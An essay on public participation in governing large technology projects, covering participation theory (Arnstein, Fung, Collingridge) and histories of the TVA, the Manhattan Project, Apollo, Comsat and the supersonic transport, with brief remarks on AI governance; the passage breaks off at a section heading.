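# Public participation in governing transformative technology projects

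## What the public can decide, and by what routes

Public participation in governing technology means that members of the public take part in decisions about a technology in ways other than choosing representatives. People speak at hearings, vote in referendums, or sit on panels selected by lot. More is at stake in a transformative technology project, which is an organised, heavily funded effort to build a technology that people expect to change a whole society. The usual examples are the atomic bomb, nuclear power, the Moon landings, genetic engineering and now advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments directed the bomb and the Moon landings, but private companies are building the most capable AI systems, so people who want to influence those systems have to reach different decision-makers.

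A project has a public mandate when a public has authorized it, through a law, a vote or a body acting for that public, to pursue a stated aim. A body has binding authority when others must carry out its decisions. Consultation is much weaker because the decision-maker asks for views but can ignore them. If the decision-maker also has a duty to respond, it must answer each recommendation publicly and give reasons.

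### The decisions inside a project

Suppose an electricity company wants to build a nuclear reactor beside a small town. Somebody has to decide whether the country should build reactors at all, and for what purpose, such as cheap power, less coal, or perhaps material for weapons. Somebody also has to decide how fast to build them and where, set limits on radiation and on how the plant runs, and check that the operator keeps to those limits. Different people usually make these decisions, often years apart, and the public can have a strong say over one and none over another.

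In practice, the public can take part in later decisions more easily than earlier ones. Levidow studied official assessments of agricultural biotechnology that included lay people, and concluded that the assessments helped somewhat to hold governments accountable for the criteria of regulation, but not for the choice of which innovations to pursue. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, criticises officials for describing technology as a race, which limits debate to how fast to go and who leads. He argues that research keeps branching, and that the more political questions are "which way?", "who says?" and "why?". *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* distinguishes appraising a technology from committing to it, since a town could spend a year appraising a reactor after the government had already committed the money.

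### The routes and what each can bind

A legislature can make every decision on the list. It can fund or forbid a project, write its aim into law and create the inspectorate, and its acts are binding. Its weak point is its link to voters, who choose candidates on many issues at once. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, notes that officials may not know what the public wants on issues that arise between elections or cut across party platforms.

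Court rulings are also binding, though judges mostly review whether a decision was lawful and seldom consider whether it was wise. The United States' National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of their major actions, and judges could review whether they had complied. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino, then a senior adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), grants that the Act let new interests into agency decisions. He also thinks it led everyone to treat participation as combat, which benefited groups with the money and staff to fight.

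Public hearings are open to anyone, but most are only a form of consultation, because officials promise no more than to consider the testimony. The people who attend are often unrepresentative. Fiorino reports that in a North Carolina water-planning programme with seventeen methods of participation, from newsletters to workshops, over half of the participants represented an organised interest group.

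Surveys reach people who would never attend a meeting, but the surveyor sets the options. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) describes surveys in American anti-poverty programmes that repeatedly reported that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could have, and Arnstein suspects that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

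A referendum, a vote by all eligible voters on a specific question, can bind a government if the law provides for it. But voters normally don't write the question, and they get little chance to question engineers. Sortition, or choosing people by lot, gives a small group days to examine the evidence and talk to experts. The group is usually matched to the population on traits such as age and region, but it can usually only make recommendations. Fiorino, who favours such panels, says that giving one the power of decision would be "neither legally possible nor desirable".

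Ownership gets less attention than the other routes, although owners can set the aim and pace of an enterprise directly. Arnstein's examples are small. One is a farmers' marketing cooperative in Alabama with 1,150 members and an elected board of two poor black farmers from each of ten counties. Another is a metal and wool plant that its employees were to own through a trust. Both started on federal grants, and a public that wanted to own a reactor would need much more money.

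### Measuring the power: a ladder and a cube

Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and she wrote the ladder partly out of exasperation with it. It has eight rungs, and the citizens' power over the outcome rises with each:

1. Manipulation: officials put citizens on a rubber-stamp committee to engineer their support.
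2. Therapy: officials treat the citizens, and not the policy, as the thing to fix.
3. Informing: facts flow one way, from officials to citizens.
4. Consultation: citizens speak, with no assurance that anyone will act on it.
5. Placation: a few citizens get seats or an advisory role, and officials keep the right to decide.
6. Partnership: citizens and officials share planning under rules that neither side can change alone.
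7. Delegated power: citizens hold a majority of seats, or a veto.
8. Citizen control: citizens govern the programme and manage it.

Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" classes the bottom two of its eight rungs as non-participation and the next three as tokenism. Neighbourhoods usually moved up the ladder through seats on governing bodies, money and a threat. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to mobilise against the city's grant application. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any differences with them. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven got eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. But no Model Cities programme reached the top rung, because federal law left the final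 veto with the elected council.

Fung calls the ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool, mainly because it combines a measure of how much influence people have with the judgment that more is better. In some settings, he argues, advice is the right role for the public. He instead describes participation using three questions. The first is who takes part, which may be officials, paid representatives of interests, committed volunteers, a random sample, or whoever turns up. The second is how they communicate, which may mean listening, stating a preference, developing one by studying the matter, bargaining, or deliberating towards agreement. The third is what authority they have, which ranges from learning something themselves, through swaying public opinion and giving advice, to governing jointly with officials or deciding outright. The answers place any arrangement at a point inside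 what he calls the democracy cube.

The table shows where the reactor falls on both scales. Fung himself plots the expert agency and the typical hearing, and Arnstein classifies hearings as consultation. The other placements extend their reasoning.

| Who decides on the reactor | Arnstein's rung | Who takes part | How they communicate | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, alone | None | Expert officials | Technical expertise | Officials decide |
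| The regulator, after a public hearing | 4, consultation | Whoever comes | Most listen, a few speak | Advice |
| The regulator, after a panel drawn by lot reports | 4 or 5 | A random sample | Study and deliberation | Advice |
| A joint board on which townspeople hold five of eleven seats and officials cannot overrule them alone | 6, partnership | Committed residents | Negotiation | Joint government |
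| A cooperative that the residents own and run | 8, citizen control | Residents and the board they elect | Debate and votes | Residents decide |

The hearing and the panel are close together on Arnstein's ladder but far apart in the cube, which is a fair argument for using the cube. The ladder is better at identifying a well-run, thoughtful panel that changes nothing. Neither scale shows which decision the participants have power over. Townspeople on the joint board might well be able to block this site without having had any part in a national decision to build twenty reactors.

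### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes this harder. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

While a reactor is still a design on paper, changing it might take a few months of drawing, but nobody has run one, so a critic cannot show that it will do harm. Thirty years later there is plenty of evidence about faults and waste, but the design is harder to change because there are operating plants, suppliers, trained staff and a grid that depends on them all. Stirling describes the general mechanism by which each choice crowds out its alternatives, and even competitive markets lock in to technologies that later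 look like poor choices. His examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water reactor, the type that came to dominate nuclear power.

Collingridge proposed a practical response to the dilemma, though people often quote it as a counsel of despair. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer those they could correct after a mistake, which would usually favour many small units over a few very large ones tied to specialised infrastructure. Later advocates of "responsible innovation" drew a different lesson, that the public should be involved "upstream", while the research is still taking shape. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that the key commitments tend to come even earlier.

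Early in a project, neither a public panel nor the experts have much evidence about the consequences, so the public's lack of understanding is a weak reason for leaving it out at that stage. The dilemma also suggests that a single vote at the start is a poor mandate. A public that approves a first reactor would need a real chance to change its mind before the tenth.

### Why involve the public at all

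Fiorino sorted the reasons for participation into three kinds, which Webler and Tuler (1998) restate in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*. Substantive reasons concern the quality of the decision, since lay people know things that scientists miss. Normative reasons rest on the principle that people in a democracy ought to have a part in decisions that affect them. Instrumental reasons concern other goals that participation serves, such as public trust or fewer lawsuits. Webler and Tuler add that opponents of participation argue on the same three grounds.

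Some good small-scale examples support the substantive reason for public participation. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents whom local shops overcharged needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shops gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a cheque, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. It is not obvious how far this example of local knowledge applies to reactor physics, though it applies better to evacuation routes.

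The evidence on trust is mixed. Sweden's government first responded to a dispute over nuclear expansion with public education. From late 1973, some 80,000 people joined about 10,000 study circles on energy, and officials expected a consensus behind the programme to emerge. According to the evaluation that Fiorino cites, participants' attitudes to nuclear power barely differed from anyone else's, and many came out more confused. In a survey of five Massachusetts towns about accepting a hazardous-waste plant, offers of compensation made almost no difference to people's willingness. A proposal to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections increased it most. Survey answers are not votes, but the contrast suggests that offering people some control may do more to win acceptance than giving them information.

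The normative reason for participation does not depend on this kind of evidence because, as Stirling notes, it rests on the openness and accountability of the process, whatever the outcome. He is wary of the instrumental reason, which is to win acceptance for a predetermined outcome.

### Four views of who should decide

One view is that elected representatives already have a mandate to decide. Every adult has one vote, the winners must weigh a project such as a reactor against hospitals and taxes, and voters can remove them. A hearing of self-selected enthusiasts has no comparable claim to speak for the public. This is a strong argument against letting the loudest participants decide, but a weaker argument that elections are enough. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968.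 Fung and Wright, in *Thinking about Empowered Participatory Governance*, argue more broadly that elections plus expert administration, a nineteenth-century design, seem increasingly ill suited to new problems. Fung himself thinks participation should complement representatives and experts, not replace them.

**Experts.** Whether a cooling system will fail is a factual question, and a majority that gets it wrong can kill people. Some decisions cannot wait for months of deliberation, and discussing some facts in public would help an enemy. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out the arguments from technical difficulty and urgency for AI, and cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case where expertise rightly overrode public opinion. The argument that an AI race leaves no room for participation is of a similar kind. But the lockdowns also involved value judgements. Epidemiologists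 could estimate infections, but their expertise could not determine how much schooling to give up to reduce them. Risk assessment is full of such judgements. Stirling asks what expertise could settle how to weigh an injury against an illness, or present against future generations. When lay people worry more about a waste site than about radon gas at home, which is the greater risk, *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis* (Fiorino, 1989) interprets this as the use of different criteria, including damage to the community, rather than as foolishness.

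**Affected publics.** If a decision turns on values, the people who will live with the result have the best claim to make it, either directly or through a representative body chosen by lottery. In 1983 the EPA faced a copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, whose arsenic emissions it expected to cause about four lung cancers a year. The best equipment would cut that to one, but its cost would close the plant, on which the local economy depended. The agency held three public workshops on this choice, which no formula could settle. Residents of a nearby island, who breathed the emissions but did not need the jobs, seem to have grown more sympathetic to those who did. But a survey found that participants were still not especially well informed about the risk afterwards, and the smelter closed for economic reasons before the experiment could show much. Deciding who counts as affected is a harder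 problem. A reactor's neighbours bear most of the local risk while a whole country uses the power. For AI, *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone will feel the effects and so everyone should have a part in governing it. If a randomly chosen panel has binding power, a further worry is that nobody can vote it out of office.

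**Developers and users.** In a free society people do not need the public's permission to make things. Developers work within limits set by law, and anyone who dislikes a product can refuse it, which is a more individual form of consent than any vote. Many developers trying many things may also find uses that no committee would have approved. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports a version of this argument from defenders of open-source AI, who fear that rules written for large firms would impose corporate obligations on hobbyists and stifle "grassroots innovation". The argument is strongest for products that affect only the buyer. It is much weaker for a reactor, because the families living next to it bear the risk whether or not they buy the electricity. It also assumes that the law already addresses what the developer is building.

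## State projects from the Tennessee Valley to the Moon, 1933 to 1969

Between 1933 and 1969, the US Congress usually held a public vote to authorise the first big project using a technology that the law did not yet address. The exception was the atomic bomb, which Congress funded even though almost none of its members knew what the money was for.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in May 1933 at President Franklin Roosevelt's request. It was a government corporation meant to control floods and improve navigation on the Tennessee River, sell electricity from the dams, make fertiliser, and help farmers in one of the poorest parts of the country. The President appointed its three directors with the Senate's consent, and Congress could remove any of them by a joint vote of its two houses. The TVA had a clear public mandate because an elected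 body had set its aims in law and could change them.

People in the valley could influence only some decisions. Towns chose whether to buy the authority's electricity, and voters in Knoxville and Memphis approved it. Families living where the reservoirs would go had no such choice, because the authority could force them to sell their land. Private power companies fought the authority in court, where in 1936 the Supreme Court upheld its right to sell power from one of its dams. The authority's directors disagreed bitterly about how hard to fight these companies, and Roosevelt dismissed the chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes disputes over the authority as a danger to the whole project.

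David Lilienthal, another of the directors, argued that such a powerful federal body was still democratic, and called his theory the "grass roots" doctrine. The authority had its offices in the valley, not in Washington, and was supposed to work through institutions that local people already knew, such as state colleges, county farm advisers and local associations. The federal government would set the broad aims, and the people of the valley would take part in carrying them out. Lilienthal made this case to a general audience in his 1944 book *TVA: Democracy on the March*.

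During the war, the sociologist Philip Selznick studied how this worked in practice, and in 1949 he published *TVA and the Grass Roots*. He found that in agriculture "the grass roots" mostly meant the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers, who were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. The authority handed much of its farm programme to these colleges. In return it gained allies who could defend it in the region and in Congress, which mattered a lot because it had enemies among the power companies.

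Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings people into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival. In what he called formal co-optation, the organisation openly gives people seats or titles, which spreads responsibility and makes it look legitimate, but it keeps the real decisions for itself. In informal co-optation, it quietly shares real power with a group strong enough to hurt it. Selznick thought the authority's use of local voluntary associations was mostly formal co-optation, and its arrangement with the farm colleges was informal.

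The second kind led the authority to change its policy. Its agricultural staff sided with the colleges against federal agencies that helped tenant farmers and promoted soil conservation. They also helped to reverse an early policy of keeping a wide strip of land around the reservoirs in public ownership. The colleges for black students got almost no part in the programme. Neither Congress nor most of the valley's farmers had voted for any of this.

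Later scholars have disputed parts of the account. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the authority's early years and of Selznick's book, gives more weight to conflicts within Roosevelt's New Deal and to "ruthless domination". That would make the farm alliance less a defensive bargain than a victory by one faction over others. On either reading, "local participation" poorly describes an arrangement that left out most local people. Formal co-optation is easy to place on Arnstein's ladder, as placation. Informal co-optation is harder to spot because outsiders did gain power over the programme, and one has to ask which ones.

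### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed a great deal of electricity, which is partly why the Army put its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the TVA's territory. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt himself approved production of a bomb in January 1942, gave the Army responsibility for building the plants that June, and approved the detailed plans in December. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and it rivalled the American car industry in size.

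Only Congress could fund the Manhattan Project. At first officials used money approved for other purposes, such as the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers, but by 1944 they wanted more. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked congressional leaders for $800 million and for help in hiding it. They put the money under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even his own staff. Edmondson read the record of the floor debates in both houses and found no real discussion of the bill's contents.

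By February 1945 the project was becoming harder to keep secret. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, handled much of the money. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Members had heard about the project from constituents, including rumours of waste and expensive housing. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman inspect the site at Pasco, Washington. Two weeks before the memorandum, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and was vital to winning the war. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

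Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another House spending subcommittee, did object. He told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what public money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel had leverage mainly because the House was due to debate a spending report within days, and an angry speech there could have done a lot of damage. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested a tour of the two main sites for two senators and two congressmen, whom congressional leaders would choose for their discretion. Edmondson reports that Engel visited Oak Ridge with a handful of colleagues after Truman had become President.

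The secrecy had a serious defence, since American officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and an open debate would have told the German government what the United States was doing. But this is a better reason for hiding the project from the public than for leaving nobody outside the executive able to question it. The few members of Congress who knew the secret seem to have protected it, and there is little sign that they examined the project. Congress voted appropriations that looked lawful, but a legislature cannot really authorise an aim it has never heard of, so the bomb had no public mandate.

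Aftergood (2014) describes the Manhattan Project as a template for later secret government programmes, with hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress. He adds that even this project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

### Objections from inside the project

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the main reason many of the project's scientists had for building the bomb. In June, seven of them at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for Stimson. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They expected other countries to have bombs within about ten years whatever the United States did. They argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on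 Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach such an agreement. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, after which the United States could still use it on Japan if the United Nations and public opinion at home approved.

The committee had to guess what public opinion would be. Polls had found that Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan even if it would shorten the war, and the committee doubted that an informed public would support the bomb. It also answered an argument that Congress and taxpayers would want a return on their money, although they did not know they had spent it.

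The committee was probably wrong about the public, at least in the short run. Gallup found in August 1945 that a large majority of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. But the respondents had known about the weapon for only a few days, and the war was ending.

The report had little chance of changing the decision. On 1 June the Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would not have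 adequate warning of what the next one would be like. A panel of scientists advising the Interim Committee then found "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", so there were scientists on both sides of the dispute.

In July the physicist Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, tried again with a narrower request, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it. They accepted that atomic bombs might be effective in war, but asked the President not to use them unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing the terms, had refused to surrender. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, and it then went through Colonel Kenneth Nichols to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves kept it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor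 Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

The laboratory also held a ballot, which was probably the closest thing to a vote on the bomb before Hiroshima. Daniels (1945) described the procedure to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Section chiefs showed the options to some of their staff individually, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in the most effective way. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender, and someone later manipulated the figures to suggest that 87% favoured some sort of military use. The result is hard to interpret because a military demonstration in Japan might have meant bombing an empty bay or a town.

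Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". People could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, he recalled, but they never got a reaction. Nobody had a duty to respond to them, though they were among the best-informed people in the country on the subject. This fell short of consultation, because their views did not reach the man who was deciding.

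### The fight over peacetime control

Most Americans learned about the atomic bomb and the project that had built it on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the project. Now that the project was public, people argued openly about atomic energy for almost a year.

The War Department had prepared the May-Johnson bill, named for its sponsors in Congress. It would have created a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and sweeping powers over atomic research. Anyone who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. In October, Truman called for the bill's quick passage. Some of the project's most famous physicists, including Enrico Fermi and, with misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, found it acceptable. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge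 did not, because they had tolerated military control of research in wartime and did not want to make it permanent.

This time the scientists could object without going through Groves. They organised, lobbied in Washington and slowed the bill down, while Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural manoeuvre to hold it up in the Senate. According to the American Physical Society, Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Groves testified against it, complaining of weak security, too small a role for the military, and civilian custody of the weapons. He lost on the main point, civilian control. Both houses passed the McMahon bill in the summer of 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August as the Atomic Energy Act.

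The Act gave the whole programme to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five full-time civilians. Truman chose Lilienthal, of the TVA, as its first chairman. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Officials could no longer lawfully withhold information from the responsible committee, as Patterson had from Engel.

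The public gained less. An espionage case in February 1946 helped toughen the bill's secrecy provisions, and the final Act restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, as reported in Physics World, this rule could be read as making such information "born secret", no matter who discovered it or where. The Act also did not specify who could order the use of a nuclear weapon. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that its provisions cover who makes and holds the weapons. The commission kept custody of almost the entire stockpile under Truman, but from President Eisenhower's time the military held nearly all of it.

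Public argument changed who ran the programme within a year, against the Army's wishes. But the argument was mostly about control, and it came too late to affect the decisions to build and use the bomb. The outsiders who shaped the law were mainly scientists with inside knowledge that ordinary citizens could not have had. The new commission went on to license civilian power stations, and the expertise required still made it hard for ordinary citizens to take part. By the end of the 1960s, opponents of particular plants were taking the commission to court.

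### Apollo and the opinion polls

Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American national income a year. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they contrast the secret, military Manhattan Project with the open, civilian Apollo programme to argue against recent calls for an AI Manhattan Project.

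On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy proposed to a joint session of Congress that the United States land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely by the end of the decade. He warned that it would be expensive and told members that the final decision was theirs. Congress then had to fund the project every year, after public hearings, and in 1963 it cut the administration's request. When Kennedy suggested that year that the Americans and Soviets might go to the Moon together, Congress barred the space agency NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

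Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected polls from the 1960s and found that Americans were mostly unenthusiastic about the space program. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third of the country wanted to cut the space budget and only 16% wanted to increase it. Three and a half years later, the figures were 40% and 14%. More than half of respondents said Apollo was worth the cost only once, in July 1969, when the figure reached 53% just after the first Moon landing.

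The effect didn't last. The New Atlantis cites a Harris poll from April 1970 in which 39% said the landing had been worth the money and 56% said it had not. Yet Pew Research Center reports that in 1971, 81% agreed that nothing could equal seeing the astronauts walk on the Moon live on television. Many people evidently enjoyed the landing but would have preferred to spend the money on something else.

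Launius writes that a majority nearly always opposed government spending on a Moon trip, with October 1965 as the one exception, but the margins could be small. In a 1967 Harris poll that HuffPost describes, 46% opposed the goal of landing a man on the Moon and 43% supported it. Wording also makes a large difference. KEYT reports that in a 2003 survey, support for a new Moon programme fell by 22 points when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". Launius also notes that about 80% of the public has favoured roughly the existing level of space funding since 1965, which is hard to reconcile with some of his other figures.

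In November 1962 a White House tape recorded Kennedy telling NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I am not that interested in space." The only justification for such "fantastic expenditures", he said, was to reach the Moon before the Russians. Speed and rank were almost the whole point, which clearly illustrates Stirling's complaint about races. But Kennedy's 1961 speech had publicly presented space as part of the struggle with the Soviet Union, so Congress knew what it was voting for and broadly why.

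Majority support for the programme at its actual price seems too strict a test of whether Apollo had a public mandate. Apollo passed that test for a few weeks in 1969 at most, and many ordinary public services would fail it in a bad year. A poll about a single programme also doesn't make anyone choose between it and everything else in the budget, as a legislature must. Popularity can also be too lenient a test. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings once they had heard of them, but their approval in August 1945 could not authorise what officials had done in 1942.

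A better test seems to be whether a body with the legal power to approve a project knew its aim and had regular chances to withdraw approval. Apollo passes this test because members of Congress could read the budget and vote it down, and the press could report the debate. As budgets shrank, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970. But Collingridge's dilemma applies to open projects as well as secret ones. The annual vote on Apollo was a weaker check in 1967 than in 1962, because by 1967 the country had built the launch sites and trained the crews, and stopping would have meant writing off most of the cost.

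This test sets a fairly low bar. Apollo's mandate came entirely through representatives, and people who wanted cleaner water or job training instead could only tell a pollster. Launius thinks that a programme like this needs the agreement of political leaders and "at least public acquiescence". In a later study, which Cowing (2018) summarises in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, he concludes that public support mattered less to NASA than most people had assumed, and that a small base of supporters had advanced its work.

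### Comsat and its public directors

While NASA was preparing for the Moon, Congress had to decide who would own communications satellites. Private businesses and advocates of public ownership fought over the question in hearings in 1961 and 1962, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. Critics of private ownership objected that taxpayers had already paid for the rockets. A group of senators filibustered the bill for private ownership until the Senate voted to end debate.

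The U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* was a compromise. It authorised a private, profit-making company, soon known as Comsat, with the public purpose of helping to build a worldwide satellite system as quickly as practicable, with attention to poorer countries and to passing on the benefits in quality and price. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of the voting shares. Anyone could buy the rest, at no more than $100 each in the first sale, but no single outside shareholder could hold more than 10%. This was a form of public ownership in which people's votes depended on how many shares they could afford.

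The board had fifteen directors. The communications companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three to three-year terms with the Senate's consent. The President's appointees could attend, argue and vote on the same formal terms as the other twelve. Congress gave them no veto, no staff of their own and no separate duty to report to the public or the President. It also did not specify whether they should put the public's interest ahead of the company's when the two conflicted.

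On paper, the President's three public directors had more power than their number suggests, because they could decide the matter if the communications companies' six directors disagreed with the other shareholders' six. But on a question where all the shareholders wanted the same thing, such as higher profits, the public directors would lose by twelve votes to three. They also had no rule like the one that stopped officials from overruling the Philadelphia residents Arnstein described, which puts them at about the level of placation.

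Congress placed the stronger public powers outside the company's board. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated telephone and broadcasting companies, had to approve the satellite system's technical characteristics and any later share issues or borrowing. It could also make sure that savings reached customers through lower rates and order the company to add facilities. If the Secretary of State advised that the national interest required a link to a particular country, the commission had to start proceedings to require one. The Attorney General could sue the company for any practice inconsistent with the Act's stated purposes. Congress expressly reserved the right to amend or repeal the Act at any time.

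The Attorney General's power to enforce Comsat's public aims in court was unusual, since most companies can change their purpose whenever their owners like. Ordinary citizens could not bring such a case under that provision, and the aims were broad enough to leave a lot of room for argument.

Congress later revised the rules for electing the company's board but kept the three directors appointed by the President. The Senate Commerce Committee (1999) recommended another amendment, to promote competition and privatisation, because technology and markets had changed so much in thirty-seven years. Legislators could revise the company's mandate throughout this period, a power the presidential directors did not have.

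| Project | Openness | Authorisation | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Public law and aims, but a less visible bargain with farm interests | Congress, by statute in 1933 | Congress; courts could block unlawful acts, and towns could refuse its electricity |
| Manhattan Project | Secret until August 1945 | Roosevelt, with money from a Congress that mostly did not know the aim | The President; Congress only in theory |
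| Apollo | Public aim, deadline and budget | Congress, at Kennedy's request, with new money each year | Congress, every year, at a rising cost |
| Comsat | Public law, with annual reports to Congress | Congress, by statute in 1962 | Congress, by repeal; regulators and courts could block particular acts, but the three public directors could not do so alone |

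## Lawsuits, referendums and a citizen review board, 1969 to 1980

Congress could have ended Apollo in any year of the 1960s but chose not to. In 1971 it cancelled a different large aerospace project that three presidents had backed and that had already cost nearly a billion dollars.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy asked Congress to help pay for a supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing one, Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, likens the decision to an arms race, because officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature but saw no way out of the competition. But Kennedy told Congress that stopping might be justified if engineers failed to solve the technical problems, the plane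 lost money, or its sonic booms disturbed the public too much.

A sonic boom is the bang that people hear when the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft reaches the ground. People can hear it along the plane's entire supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months to find out whether they would tolerate them. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people had complained, and claims for broken glass and plaster cost $218,000. The FAA stayed optimistic as the planned aircraft got heavier. By 1969 it weighed more than twice what Kennedy had proposed, and its expected boom at cruising speed was about 50% stronger than the average one over Oklahoma City.

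William Shurcliff, a physicist, and John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends. He built a machine from scrap wood, rubber bands and an old bicycle handlebar grip to address newsletters to some 4,000 members. He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, with maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. His handbook against the plane sold more than 100,000 copies.

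President Nixon ordered two reviews of the SST when he took office in 1969. A panel of officials concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable, and a separate group of outside experts recommended ending the development contracts. Nixon continued the project that September, saying he wanted the United States to go on leading the world in air transport, and his administration tried to keep the reviews confidential. All three of Kennedy's reasons for stopping the project now applied, but nothing required a president to act on them.

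That left Congress. The House narrowly approved more money in May 1970, the Senate cut it all in December, and the two houses compromised by funding the plane until March 1971 and then voting again. On 18 March the House voted 217 to 204 to delete $134 million for prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). Nixon telephoned and wrote to undecided Republican senators before the Senate voted, as Time's *The Congress* recounts, but he lost 17 members of his own party. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. The House narrowly reversed itself in May, but the Senate then voted 58 to 37 to cut $85.3 million for continued development.

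*The Supersonic Transport* gives Shurcliff more credit than anyone else for keeping supersonic planes from flying over the United States. How much his league contributed to the funding vote is harder to judge, because the economics had always been poor. Kennedy had used market estimates from a research institute that had concluded there was no economic case for the programme. The objections to noise and cost also overlapped, since an airliner that must slow down over land loses much of its advantage.

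The vote could decide only what Congress paid for. It had no effect on Concorde, which began passenger flights in 1976, and it would not have stopped a company from building an SST with its own money. The FAA's 1972 rule went further because it barred commercial jets from making sonic booms over American land, no matter who had built them.

### What an agency had to do before licensing a reactor

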